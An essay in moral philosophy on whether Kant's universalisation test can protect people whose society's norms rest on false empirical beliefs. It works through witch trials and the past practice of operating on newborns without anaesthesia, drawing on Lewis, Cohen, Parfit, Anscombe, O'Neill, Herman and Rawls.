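# Can sound moral reasoning protect people whose shared norms rest on false beliefs?

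## What does it mean for a society's moral norms to rest on false beliefs?

Moral norms are the shared standards by which members of a society judge conduct as required, permitted or forbidden. People usually hold them together with beliefs about how the world is. A norm that bars women from public office comes with beliefs about what women are capable of, and one that requires a sacrifice before the harvest comes with beliefs about what makes crops grow. Some of these beliefs are false, and a whole community can hold them for generations. Philosophers disagree about how far good moral reasoning can help people in that position. Much of the dispute concerns Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who proposed that a person test her conduct by asking whether she could will that everyone act on the same principle. Barbara Herman, a leading interpreter of Kant, holds that people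 can use this test only with moral knowledge they have already learned from their society, and some societies teach falsehoods.

Witch trials are a familiar example. In *Mere Christianity*, C. S. Lewis (1952) recalled a man asking whether the English had acted rightly when they put witches to death three hundred years earlier. Lewis answered that the reason modern people do not execute witches is that they do not believe witches exist. If they really thought that some of their neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using the powers they got in return to kill people, drive them mad or bring bad weather, they would agree that these neighbours deserved the death penalty if anyone did. Lewis concluded that giving up the executions showed an advance in knowledge but not in morals, just as a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks the house has no mice has not become more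 humane.

Lewis was defending the view that one standard of right conduct holds in every era, and he thought people exaggerate moral disagreement by counting factual disagreements as moral ones. His point is useful well beyond that defense, though it explains less about the witch trials than he thought.

### Principle and empirical premise

The diagnosis works by splitting a norm in two. "Witches ought to be put to death" combines a moral principle, about what should happen to people who kill their neighbours, with an empirical premise, which is a belief about how the world is as opposed to how anyone ought to act. A magistrate who accepts both might reason like this:

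- People who deliberately kill their neighbours ought to be put to death.
- This woman has deliberately killed her neighbours, by witchcraft.
- So this woman ought to be put to death.

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The magistrate's argument is valid but unsound, whatever one thinks of the death penalty, because nobody kills by witchcraft. He would find no fault in the inference however often he checked it.

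In logic, sound reasoning never ends in a false conclusion, so it would protect people by definition. Philosophers disagree about whether people are protected by a procedure that is sound in a looser sense, meaning a way of testing conduct that gives correct verdicts to people with true beliefs. Kant's procedure tests a maxim, the principle an agent acts on, which states what she will do, in what circumstances and for what end. The magistrate's maxim might be to execute any woman who has killed by witchcraft, in order to keep the village safe. His false belief that witchcraft can kill is part of the circumstances stated in the maxim before he tests it.

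### Cohen on facts and principles

If a norm rests on a false empirical premise and fails with it, a deeper principle may still remain. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that one always does. *Cohen on facts and principles* (Bertram, 2003) sets out the argument's three premises. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. Second, that explanation involves a deeper principle, which a person could still hold even if she came to deny the fact. Third, although the deeper principle may rest on a further fact, which raises the same question again, the series soon ends in a principle that rests on no fact.

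The philosopher David Estlund illustrates the central step with a short case. Suppose hitting people is wrong because hitting hurts. The fact that hitting hurts could not support that conclusion unless hurting people were wrong, and the wrongness of hurting does not depend on whether hitting hurts. In *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, Ronzoni and Valentini work through Cohen's own, longer example. Someone thinks we should keep our promises because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep promises. This fact matters to her because she thinks we should help people pursue their projects. She may think that because people can be happy only if they can pursue their own projects, which matters only if we ought to promote people's happiness. Cohen gave two reasons why she cannot go on like this forever. Few people will believe that there are infinitely many principles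 to find, and a person who could never finish the series would not know why she held her principles.

Asked the same questions, a witch-hunter might answer that witches ought to die because they kill, that killers ought to die because the innocent need protection from them, and that the innocent ought to be protected. Disbelief in witchcraft undermines the first answer but not the last. That is why Lewis could recognise his own morality in people who did things he would never have done.

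However, Cohen's conclusion is about how people's moral beliefs are structured, not whether those beliefs are good. As Ronzoni and Valentini observe, he did not intend the argument to show that any ultimate principle is true. The principle underlying a norm may be good or bad. Someone who thinks that one group of people ought to serve another, whatever the facts about either group, also holds a principle that no fact supports.

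A more damaging objection for anyone who looks to Cohen for reassurance comes from the political theorist Enzo Rossi (2015). In *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, he accepts that some true and substantial principles depend on no facts, but denies that they are enough to settle how we should judge particular political situations. Part of his case comes from an exchange between Cohen and David Miller, another political philosopher. Miller had argued that a principle such as "respect people's will" presupposes the fact that people are capable of self-conscious willing. Cohen replied that this fact would serve equally well as a basis for "frustrate people's will", and that a fact that supports two opposite principles equally supports neither. Rossi agrees that the fact alone does not select an action, but argues that the principle alone does not either, so both are necessary and they are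 sufficient only together.

The witch case supports Rossi's view. A village magistrate cannot act on the principle "Protect the innocent" until he has a belief about who is threatening them. If he believes what his neighbours believe, the principle leads him to execute an innocent woman. Cohen could accept this, because his thesis is about what ultimately justifies a principle, not how people apply it. But it means that a person's deepest principles can be good and unaffected by a false belief, and she can still act wrongly because of that belief.

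Ronzoni and Valentini raise a different doubt, which concerns Kant more directly. They argue that the last item in the series could be a principle of method for choosing directives about how to act, rather than such a directive itself. They count Kant's Categorical Imperative among the procedures that philosophers have used for this purpose. This may well protect Kantian theories from Cohen's criticism, but it does not help the magistrate, who has to describe his situation to himself before he can apply either a method or a principle to it.

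### Granting the false belief

We can use Lewis's thought experiment as a general check by asking whether the conduct would be permissible if the false belief were true. If so, the error was only factual. Otherwise, people also made another mistake, which correcting the belief would not have fixed.

In *Moral Mistakes, Lapses in Judgment, and Fuck-ups*, Gimbel and Stern say that an agent makes an error of fact when she does something wrong because of a false belief, and the act would have been acceptable had the belief been true. In their example, a guest at a party sees a college president drinking heavily and hears him insist on driving. The guest finds a car in the president's reserved space and lets the air out of its tyres, but the car belongs to the caterer. Disabling the president's car would have been acceptable, so the guest's mistake was about whose car it was. Gimbel and Stern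 contrast this with a person who starts from the value of autonomy, persuades herself that it is the only value, and adopts the principle of never helping anyone. When she leaves somebody to a disaster she could easily have prevented, she can have every fact about the situation right, and the fault is in her principle.

The check works only if the person running it grants empirical beliefs but not moral ones. Granting the magistrate's conviction that witches deserve to burn would let him pass automatically, along with anyone else who did wrong out of conviction. Thick terms, such as "cruel" and "chaste", make this harder because they describe and evaluate at once. A neighbour who calls a woman unchaste reports something about her behaviour and condemns it in the same word, and the person running the check has to grant the report without the condemnation. Gimbel and Stern acknowledge that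 many philosophers have doubted that anyone can separate the two cleanly. They class the thick cases with errors of principle. This is a stopgap, but it errs in the right direction because it keeps people from presenting a condemnation as information.

*Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* argues, against Cohen, that every moral principle belongs to a web of beliefs that includes factual ones, and that no principle is free of facts. If so, the distinction between principle and premise is a matter of degree. The check can still work, because it only requires changing one belief and seeing which judgements about conduct change with it. People do this whenever they ask what they would have done had they known better.

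It is harder to decide how much of a society's false belief to grant for the sake of argument. Suppose a court burns a woman alive as a witch. The sentence rests on at least two false beliefs, that there are witches who kill by magic and that this woman is one of them. If we grant only the first, the court still has to establish her guilt. Judges who convict her on a neighbour's grudge would do wrong even if witches existed. The wrong may even be worse in that case, since a real witch could presumably make somebody else look guilty.

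If we also grant the particular belief, that she has killed and will kill again, then it is permissible to stop her, and on most views to kill her if nothing less will work. Whether the court may execute her as a punishment depends on whether it may execute any murderer, which Lewis left open with "if anyone". But burning her alive fails the check even with both beliefs granted, because the pain makes nobody safer and the court would not be entitled to inflict it on an ordinary poisoner.

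A defender of the court could add more beliefs, such as that only fire destroys a witch's power, or that the torment saves her soul. Each addition excuses a little more, and an elaborate enough set of false beliefs could excuse nearly anything, which limits how much we can conclude when a practice passes the check. But the defender still has to name the beliefs and show that people acted because of them. If the judges were after the woman's land, what they would have been entitled to do to a real witch doesn't excuse them.

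Lewis was right, then, in the narrow sense that a society needs no new moral principle to stop executing people for a crime that nobody can commit. But where its courts also convicted on rumour or killed by torture, ending those practices was a moral improvement, and it could have come while everyone still believed in witches. The mousetrap comparison obscures this because a trap in a house without mice hurts nothing, whereas every execution for witchcraft kills an innocent person, since there are no witches. Even people who believed in witches had reason to be careful, because they might execute someone innocent.

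The distinction also matters for what moral reasoning could have done for the magistrate. By reflecting well on his own conduct, he might have worked out that he must not burn people alive or condemn them on gossip, even while he still believed in witches. But he could not have worked out in this way that the woman had killed no one.

### Right by the facts, by the evidence and by one's own beliefs

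The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* that "wrong" has more than one sense, so there is more than one answer to whether the magistrate, who was careful and merciful but mistaken, acted wrongly. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* quotes his definitions, which build on the ordinary sense of the word. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. For the evidence-relative sense, we suppose instead that we hold the beliefs our evidence decisively supports and that these beliefs are true, and ask whether the act would then be wrong in the ordinary sense. "Right" has the same three senses.

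Parfit used six cases about a doctor to distinguish the three senses. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) goes through all six, which together cover every way the senses can conflict.

| What the doctor expects, and what happens | By the facts | By the evidence | By his beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to save the patient, against the evidence; the patient dies | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Expects to kill the patient, against the evidence; the patient lives | Right | Right | Wrong |
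| Expects to save the patient, against the evidence; the patient lives | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Expects to kill the patient, against the evidence; the patient dies | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Expects to save the patient, with good reason; the patient dies | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Expects to kill the patient, with good reason; the patient lives | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Parfit tied blame mainly to the belief-relative sense, so he would blame the doctor whenever the doctor expected to kill the patient, even if the patient recovers. This sense is also the closest to the check on witch-burning. In that check, we suppose that the beliefs behind a whole practice are true, one at a time, whereas in Parfit's definition we suppose that all of one person's beliefs about the relevant facts are true.

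Some philosophers would prefer to give "wrong" one sense and ask several questions: would this act be wrong given the facts, given the person's evidence, or given what the person believes? An article in The Philosophers' Magazine considers this option and finds it less simple than it looks. There is no clear answer to what a person ought to do given only that she made a promise, because it matters whether she made it freely, and no possible world contains just that one fact. The article finds neither approach satisfactory. The choice matters little for the magistrate, because either way there are three questions to ask about him, and their answers can differ.

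They also differ about what it would take to protect him from his society's mistake. Protecting him could mean ensuring that he does what is right by the facts. No procedure that works only from what a person already has can guarantee this, even when the person's ignorance is far more ordinary than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, against 90 for drug A. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that one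 of the other drugs would be better. We would blame her for gambling on B, even if it turned out to be the cure.

Jill knows what she does not know, but the magistrate is unaware that he is mistaken. He will do what the facts warrant only by luck or because his principles rule out the act whatever he believes about witches. For example, if he refuses on principle to execute anyone, he will spare the woman, but he will also spare every real murderer.

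Protecting him could instead mean ensuring that he acts reasonably, as his evidence supports. A good procedure can help more with this, though it matters whose evidence is meant. The evidence available to him may differ from the evidence available to anyone, especially if the village's books, sermons and learned men all agree that witches exist. He may have fair grounds for believing in witches but almost none for thinking that this particular woman is one. If he notices that gap on reflection, he will let her go, and will have acted reasonably even though he and his neighbours still wrongly believe in witches.

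Protecting him could also mean securing his innocence. He is already innocent by Parfit's belief-relative standard, provided that what he did would have been permissible if she had been a killer. Gimbel and Stern are stricter and would hold him answerable even for a well-founded mistake, while many philosophers would first ask whether he was to blame for his belief. Parfit's standard is easy to meet, since even a magistrate who had the woman killed without looking at the evidence would meet it, so long as he was sincere.

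## What must people already see as morally important before they can test a maxim?

Like the magistrate, anyone who uses Kant's test has to describe her situation to herself before she can apply a principle to it. She begins with a maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it, and asks whether such a world is possible and whether she could consistently will it. In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could get money by making them. The man cannot will that everyone act on his maxim, so he may not act on it himself.

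He would have got a different answer if he had started with the maxim "When I need money, I will ask someone to lend me some". Nothing goes wrong in a world where everyone does that. The maxim also truthfully describes what he was about to do, although it leaves out the lie.

### Anscombe's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, thought this difficulty was fatal. She called Kant's rule about maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of an action. She suggested that Kant missed the problem because he was so strict about lying that he never considered describing a lie as anything but just a lie, for example as a lie in particular circumstances. Philosophers now call this the problem of relevant descriptions.

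Onora O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, retells an example from Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man moving his arm up and down is thereby pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. All these descriptions are true of one act. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, applies Kant's test to two of them. Everyone could move their arms, so that maxim passes, but she holds that the maxim of fatally poisoning the people in a house leads to a contradiction. Someone who described the act as killing war criminals might expect yet another result.

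Simply adding detail does not help. Vaccarino Bremner borrows a series of cases from Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who doubts that general principles can capture morality. If I describe my act as causing someone pain, I will conclude that it is wrong. If I add that the pain is the legal punishment for a recognised offence, I will conclude that it is not. If I then add that the court convicted the wrong person, it is wrong again. Each added detail reverses the verdict, so an agent who stops at any point needs a reason for stopping there. Timmons generalises the point in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, concluding that unless Kantians can say which features belong in a maxim, they will get inconsistent verdicts on the same act.

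Anscombe made the same criticism of the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who she thought overlooked that people could describe a murder or a theft as something else. O'Neill replies that the problem, if it is one, must affect nearly every kind of ethics, including the religious and Aristotelian kinds that Anscombe preferred. Timmons, following David Lyons, exempts the simplest form of utilitarianism because it judges each act by its own results, which are the same under every description, but this exemption doesn't help people who reason with maxims.

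### Using the agent's own description

O'Neill, a Kantian whom Anscombe had taught, argued in 1975 that Kant had already solved the problem, because the description to test is the one on which the agent actually proposes to act. The borrower cannot pass the test by calling his act "asking for a loan" if he intends to get the money by a false promise. Timmons examines this answer in detail.

This answer deals with people who choose a convenient description of their action, but not with people who sincerely believe a bad one. O'Neill accepted that people's maxims can contain their ignorance, bias and self-deception, and concluded that Kant's theory "tells us how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". In Parfit's terms, the theory would show people what is right relative to their beliefs, or at best their evidence, but not relative to the facts.

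O'Neill also wanted agents to check their maxims for ignorance and bias before relying on them. Timmons doubts that she was entitled to ask for this. People don't know what is going on in their nerves when they sign a cheque, and they have no duty to find out first, because this ignorance does not normally matter morally. To know which gaps in their knowledge to fill, agents must already have some idea of what is morally relevant, but the test was supposed to work without one.

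Timmons finds the missing idea in another of Kant's formulations of the Categorical Imperative, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. On his reading, this formulation states what makes acts right or wrong, so it also determines which features a maxim should mention. The borrower's maxim has to mention the lie because he is using it to manipulate the lender. This is a plausible account of what matters, but the borrower still has to recognise that he is about to manipulate someone, and the formulation doesn't explain how to do that.

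### What Herman thinks people have already learned

Herman's answer, in "The Practice of Moral Judgment" (1985, reprinted in her 1993 book of the same name), concerns how people recognize what is morally important. She agreed with Anscombe that the test cannot work on just any description of an action, but denied that Kant had meant it to.

In *Distortions of Normativity*, Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) distinguish three levels in Herman's account. The most abstract is the Moral Law, the requirement to respect persons as ends in themselves, which in Herman's view gives no "substantive moral guidance" alone. The second level consists of Kant's formulations of the Categorical Imperative (CI), which state this requirement more definitely. The third is the CI procedure, in which an agent applies the Categorical Imperative to her maxim. Even this procedure gives no concrete guidance unless the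 maxim mentions what is morally important.

Herman asks what would happen if a morally naive person tried to test a maxim. This person can reason well but does not know that deceiving or hurting people matters morally. He would be very unlikely to mention the deception when describing his act, so he would test the wrong maxim. He would also have no more reason to test this act than any of the hundreds of others he performs in a day. Herman writes that "Kant's moral agents are not morally naive". The borrower tests his plan because he already suspects that something is wrong with getting money in this way.

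She calls the knowledge that he has and the naive person lacks "rules of moral salience". These rules address the naive person's two failures by alerting people to acts that need a moral justification and by supplying the terms in which people describe those acts when they test them. But the rules do not themselves create duties. Someone who has learned that deception is morally salient knows that a lie needs justifying, and she uses the CI procedure to find out whether the lie she has in mind can be justified.

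People typically acquire these rules in childhood, as part of growing up in a society. Herman distinguishes this from learning facts about the world or the rules of a particular activity, such as a game. For example, a child whose parents make her apologise for hurting her brother starts to notice, without looking for it, when something she is about to do will hurt someone. Herman describes the rules as the structure of a person's moral sensitivity, which explains why people seldom think of them as rules.

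Pauer-Studer and Velleman think Herman should have separated moral perception, which is noticing the features of a situation that call for moral thought, from a society's interpretation of abstract concepts such as respect for persons or equal consideration. A judge might see clearly that a prisoner is in pain but have learned that respect for a prisoner requires only a hearing. Someone who wants to correct him needs to know that the fault lies in his understanding of respect rather than in his perception. Pauer-Studer and Velleman also doubt that people need to hold either kind of knowledge as rules, so they prefer to speak of the social articulation of morality.

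### Why there is no ideal set, and why not every set counts

Herman doubts that there is one ideal set of rules for every society to teach. What people need to learn, and how much importance to give it, depends on their circumstances. She mentions that social and economic conditions shape temptation. For example, children may need to be especially alert to false promises where people live by lending and borrowing, while people who share everything they catch may need to watch for hoarding.

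However, she does not accept that whatever a culture teaches is a set of rules of moral salience. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher G. J. Warnock, she holds that morality has an "object". Some matters call for moral consideration in any society, and she gives examples:

- actions that hurt or deceive people;
- practices that give equal consideration to some people but not to others;
- who has what, and under what conditions;
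- how people respond to the unmet needs and wants of others.

A culture that trained its children to worry only about ritual cleanliness would not have taught them rules of moral salience. The same seems true of a culture that trained its children never to wonder about the people it leaves out.

This is a fairly weak safeguard because it is a list of subjects to attend to. A village that executed witches could have taught its children to care about injury, deceit, property and need, which are most of the subjects Herman mentions. She describes the community's task as finding a "defeasible solution" to questions that include the nature of moral agents and the right terms for describing situations. A defeasible solution is one that there could be good reason to give up. People may therefore attend to the right subjects and still be mistaken about who the moral agents are.

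### Where the rules get their authority

Since people learn these rules from their society, Herman has to explain why a Kantian should give them any weight. She cannot derive them from the CI procedure, because people use that procedure only on maxims they have already formed, and they need the rules to form those maxims. She appeals instead to the Moral Law, saying that the rules are an interpretation of the respect for persons it requires. Pauer-Studer and Velleman explain that she uses "interpretation" to mean a specific way of carrying out the law, with more detail than the law itself contains.

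Vaccarino Bremner finds textual support in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant calls people's awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", which they find in themselves rather than infer from anything else. On her reconstruction, this fact makes us conscious of ourselves as moral agents, which directs our attention to the conditions of our agency and so to the marks of human agency in general. Some of Herman's topics might follow from these, since we are vulnerable to deception because we act on our beliefs, and to injury because we act through our bodies.

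Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant's text does not support Herman's reading. Kant uses the fact of reason as a premise in an argument that leads directly to the formula of universal law, the version of the Categorical Imperative behind the test. He titles that formula "Fundamental Law of Pure Practical Reason" and marks no transition from "the moral law" to this "fundamental law", so he may have meant the same thing by both. If so, Herman has no separate Moral Law on which to base the rules, only the Categorical Imperative, which already depends on them. O'Neill also rejects Herman's reading, arguing that these passages concern the status of practical reason and not how people judge particular cases.

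This is a good objection to Herman's interpretation of the passage, though Vaccarino Bremner suggests only that the two laws may be identical. It does not affect the argument about the naive person, which does not depend on what Kant meant by a fact of reason. A Kantian could also still base the rules on the humanity formulation, as Timmons's reading would suggest, since that formulation is directly about respect for persons. But without some such basis, she could say that a community's rules differ from her own but not that they are worse.

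### O'Neill on noticing and deciding

In her later work, O'Neill rejects the idea that finding the right description is the central task of moral judgement. She treats Herman's rules as an "early warning system", useful before the main work of judgement begins, but suspects that Herman wants them to be more than that. She asks how much is left for the Categorical Imperative to do if the rules already pick out what is morally significant, and what shows that the rules a society teaches pick out the descriptions that are actually relevant.

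O'Neill bases her alternative on the difference between judging something that exists and deciding what to do. Kant described two ways of judging an existing thing. In determining judgement, a person already has a concept and asks whether it applies, as when she checks whether a bird is a chaffinch. In reflective judgement, she has only the bird and tries to work out what kind it is. O'Neill argues that practical judgement is neither, because the act does not exist yet. Someone deciding what to do has principles and must produce an act that satisfies them.

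O'Neill thinks people manage this by always applying several principles at once, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *From Principles to Practice*, her collection of essays on the subject. A shopper deciding whether to buy margarine considers what she can afford and what her husband likes to eat, and takes for granted that she will not steal it. Similarly, a person advising a friend tries to be honest, kind and respectful of his freedom. Together, these requirements rule out most of what she might do, even if they do not single out one best act.

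O'Neill admits that we cannot consider whether to stop bullying if we do not notice it. But once we have noticed it, we still have to decide whether to intervene, and she counts only this decision as practical judgement. Vaccarino Bremner replies that noticing and deciding are less separate than this suggests. Someone who sees what is happening as "bullying" already has reason to step in, while someone who sees it as "teasing" has reason to laugh it off. The reviewer adds that a person can also use her perception to look ahead, reading a situation that includes things she has not yet done. If I have to break bad news, I imagine saying it in different ways to this particular listener and try to see whether I would come across as tactful or boorish.

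These replies show that noticing guides action. They also strengthen O'Neill's complaint that Herman leaves the Categorical Imperative only a small role, at least where people use thick terms. Someone who describes an act as bullying has nearly condemned it already, so she hardly needs to imagine everyone doing it. The test matters more where the description is less loaded, as when a doctor wonders whether to withhold a frightening diagnosis.

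For people with mistaken norms, however, it makes little difference whether noticing is part of practical judgement or comes before it. A boy who has learned to see tormenting a classmate as teasing will never reach the decision that interests O'Neill. Her question about what shows that a society's rules are right is more troubling for Herman. It also applies to O'Neill's own view, which depends on people noticing the bullying too.

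### Moral literacy as a skill

Herman partly answers this question in *Moral Literacy* (1997), a pair of lectures she gave at Stanford, where she treats moral knowledge less as a set of rules than as a skill that people can improve. She defines moral literacy as "a basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge in judgment and action". She compares it with musical literacy, which a person lacks if she can date the great operas but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi. Children learn moral literacy from other people, in the idiom of a particular culture, rather than acquiring it simply by growing up.

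The skill begins with the ability to tell persons from things and to understand, in practice, that persons can make moral claims. A culture then adds its own vocabulary of basic wrongs and injuries. Having the basic skill does not make people good, but Herman thinks it makes them responsible for much that they fail to see. She compares them to a driver with a blind spot over her right shoulder. The blind spot "gives her a task, not an excuse", so we expect her to discover it in time and to turn her head further or adjust her mirrors.

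Other people's complaints can reveal such gaps. Suppose a man thinks of his behaviour as good-natured play, and a woman tells him that it humiliates her. In Herman's view, he can still argue about whether he is doing wrong, but he knows at once that he is not free to describe the behaviour however he likes. If it does humiliate her, he must stop. This bears on the problem of relevant descriptions, because the person he has affected gives him a better description, which he can act on before revising the rest of his moral outlook. But he has to regard her as someone whose complaints count, and he learned to do that, or failed to, in the same society that taught him to call his behaviour play.

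Herman also considers what she calls new moral facts, such as the recognition that sexual harassment is an injury, or the discovery that doctors who made decisions for their patients without proper consent were violating the patients' autonomy. She contrasts these cases with ignorance of plain facts, such as when nobody knew before 1920 that the lead in paint could harm children. People know they may make such factual discoveries and can respond appropriately when they do. New moral facts are harder to accept because they call into question practices that decent people have relied on with confidence, and these people often become defensive or carry on as before.

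She thinks people judge better when they know the reasons for their moral rules. Someone who knows that truthfulness matters because people depend on one another's word can recognise a form of deception that no rule mentions. Someone who has only memorised "do not lie" may miss it, or may apply the rule where it protects nobody.

Whether people can learn morality in this way depends partly on their institutions. Herman argues that individuals can examine their values only if those values are open to evaluation. If rules rest on the authority of a ruler or a tradition, people can learn to defer to them instead of evaluating them, even when the rules are just. So although a morally literate person can correct much of what her society taught her, her ability to do so also comes from that society.

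In her review of *Moral Literacy*, the 2007 book that includes the lectures, Adrienne Martin points out that Herman puts a distinctly Kantian skill at the foundation of moral literacy. It is therefore not very surprising that Herman finds a natural fit between moral literacy and Kantian values. Martin also observes that Herman does not say how close real people come to the virtuous agent she describes, and takes some of Herman's remarks to imply that they are not very close.

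Herman has since moved further from her 1985 account. In his review of her 2021 book, *The Moral Habitat*, Ameriks (2022) reports that she now denies there is any "categorical imperative procedure". She thinks people should instead understand what each duty is for. The duty to tell the truth, for example, protects rational communication, and someone who understands this can sometimes see that an exception would serve the same purpose. If there is no procedure that needs a correctly worded maxim, Anscombe's objection loses its original target. But people still have to recognise the values at stake in what they are doing. Herman holds that every human being has the capacity to respond to these values, but she acknowledges that societies can keep people from using that capacity properly by creating fear and racial anxiety.

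## Where does a false belief enter the test, and how does it change the verdict?

The American political philosopher John Rawls, in *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000), divided Kant's test into four steps, which makes it easier to see where a false belief can get in. He agreed with Herman that people need some moral sensibility before they can use the test, and he warned against treating it as an algorithm. The steps are:

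1. I state my maxim in full: I am to do X in circumstances C, to bring about Y, unless Z.
2. I generalise it, so that everyone is to do X in those circumstances and for that end.
3. I turn it into a law of nature, so that everyone always does X in those circumstances, as if by instinct.
4. I add this law to the existing laws of nature and work out what the world would be like once the effects had settled.

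Rawls calls the result an "adjusted social world". I may act on my maxim only if I could intend to act on it as a member of that world and could also will that world to exist.

Even Kant's example of the borrower depends, at the fourth step of the test, on a belief about the world. Rawls points out that when Kant expects people to stop believing false promises, he is assuming that they learn from experience and remember the past. A borrower who thought lenders forgot every unpaid debt overnight would expect false promises to keep working, so he could intend to make one even in a world where everyone did.

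Rawls allows for the agent's beliefs at two points. At the first step, he assumes that the maxim is rational given what the agent believes, and that these beliefs are rational in the circumstances. This would exclude a magistrate who condemned a woman on a rumour, but not one who believed in witches because every learned author said they existed. At the fourth step, the agent uses the laws of nature "as these are understood by us". If everyone misunderstands them in the same way, the adjusted social world will contain the same mistake.

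Rawls also restricts what agents may consider when they ask whether they could will that world. He does this to answer an objection from Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who imagined a man so strong and independent that he would gladly do without help, and so could will a world in which nobody helped anyone. Rawls requires agents to give priority to "true human needs", which are much the same for everyone, and to reason as if they did not know what place they would have in that world. The strong man therefore cannot assume that he would be strong there. For the same reason, the nobles in a society of nobles and serfs cannot adopt a maxim of helping only one another.

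Rawls's limits on information work well against self-interest. But they exclude only particular information, such as who I am and what I want. The false beliefs a society shares are usually general, so they remain in the test. Rawls counts education as a true need, but suppose the nobles think serfs have no use for it. A noble can sincerely imagine that he might be a serf and still will a world without schools for serfs, because he expects that he would not miss them.

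### Operating on newborns with little or no anaesthetic

Well into the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a medical review, cites a report from that decade on surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. In 77% of cases, the baby received either muscle relaxants alone or muscle relaxants with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants paralyse a patient without relieving pain, so these babies could not have cried or pulled away.

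Many doctors believed that newborns might not be able to feel pain. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, trace the belief to several arguments. Researchers in early neurological studies had concluded that newborns reacted to painful stimuli without using the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Some researchers argued that babies could not interpret pain as adults do if they did not remember it. Others argued that a high pain threshold would protect babies during birth. Doctors also pointed out that newborns' nerves have little myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up nerve signals.

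Doctors also feared the drugs. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988), a report on a trial in newborns, attributes the widespread use of nitrous oxide and muscle relaxants to concern about the side effects of other anaesthetics. According to *Fetal Pain*, a more recent review, many clinicians in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that newborns could not feel pain.

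A conscientious surgeon in 1980 might believe both that newborns barely feel pain and that anaesthetics are dangerous for them. His maxim would be to operate on newborns who need surgery to survive, using a muscle relaxant and little or no anaesthetic, in order to spare them that danger.

**Step 1.** The maxim is sincere, and rational given his beliefs. It does not mention pain because he thinks the operation causes hardly any. He has learned that hurting people needs a justification, and he would never operate this way on a six-year-old, but his false belief keeps him from seeing that he is about to hurt someone.

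**Step 2.** The surgeon supposes that everyone who operates on newborns is to do the same. Views about who counts can affect the test here, because someone who leaves a group out entirely will not ask whether its members could accept the law. The surgeon does not leave the baby out. He is trying to save its life, and Kant himself, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, called a child a person brought into the world by its parents without its consent. The surgeon is mistaken only about what the baby can feel.

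**Step 3.** He imagines surgeons always operating in this way, as if by a law of nature. This requires no new belief about babies.

**Step 4.** He adds this law to human physiology as he and his colleagues understand it. In the world he predicts, more babies survive surgery and hardly any suffer. He can intend to operate this way in that world, because nothing his colleagues do will prevent it. To decide whether he could will that world, he must suppose that he might be one of the babies. Rawls also asks agents to imagine that the adjusted world has always existed, so the surgeon must suppose that he might have been operated on this way as a newborn. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks he would have lived, felt very little and remembered nothing.

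So the maxim passes. The surgeon may also ask whether he is treating the baby's humanity as an end, but this is unlikely to change his mind. He thinks that respecting a patient who cannot speak means doing what is best for that patient, and he believes he is doing so. On Rawls's reading, the humanity formulation directs us to look at an action from the point of view of the people it affects, but it cannot add any requirement beyond those the four steps produce. When the surgeon looks at the operation from the baby's point of view, he finds almost no experience to consider. If the formulation states what makes acts right or wrong, as Timmons holds, the operation may well be wrong whatever the surgeon believes, but he would need to know the facts to see that it is wrong.

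### Testing the two premises

Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987), in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*, compared the usual practice with a better anaesthetic in sixteen preterm babies who needed surgery on the ductus arteriosus. All sixteen received nitrous oxide and curare. The researchers randomly chose eight to receive fentanyl as well, a powerful opioid painkiller, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

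The eight babies without fentanyl had significantly greater hormonal responses to the operation, including changes in adrenaline, noradrenaline and glucagon, and greater changes in blood glucose and lactate. On the second and third days afterwards, their urine showed signs that they were breaking down more muscle. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications after the operation. The babies given fentanyl needed less ventilator support, according to *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*.

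The trial had only eight babies in each group, and hormone levels cannot prove that anyone feels anything. Anand and Hickey distinguish pain, which has strong emotional associations, from nociception, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, researchers should discuss only nociception in newborns. So the trial tests the surgeon's belief about the drugs more directly than his belief about pain. He thought leaving out the opioid protected babies, but the babies who went without it did worse.

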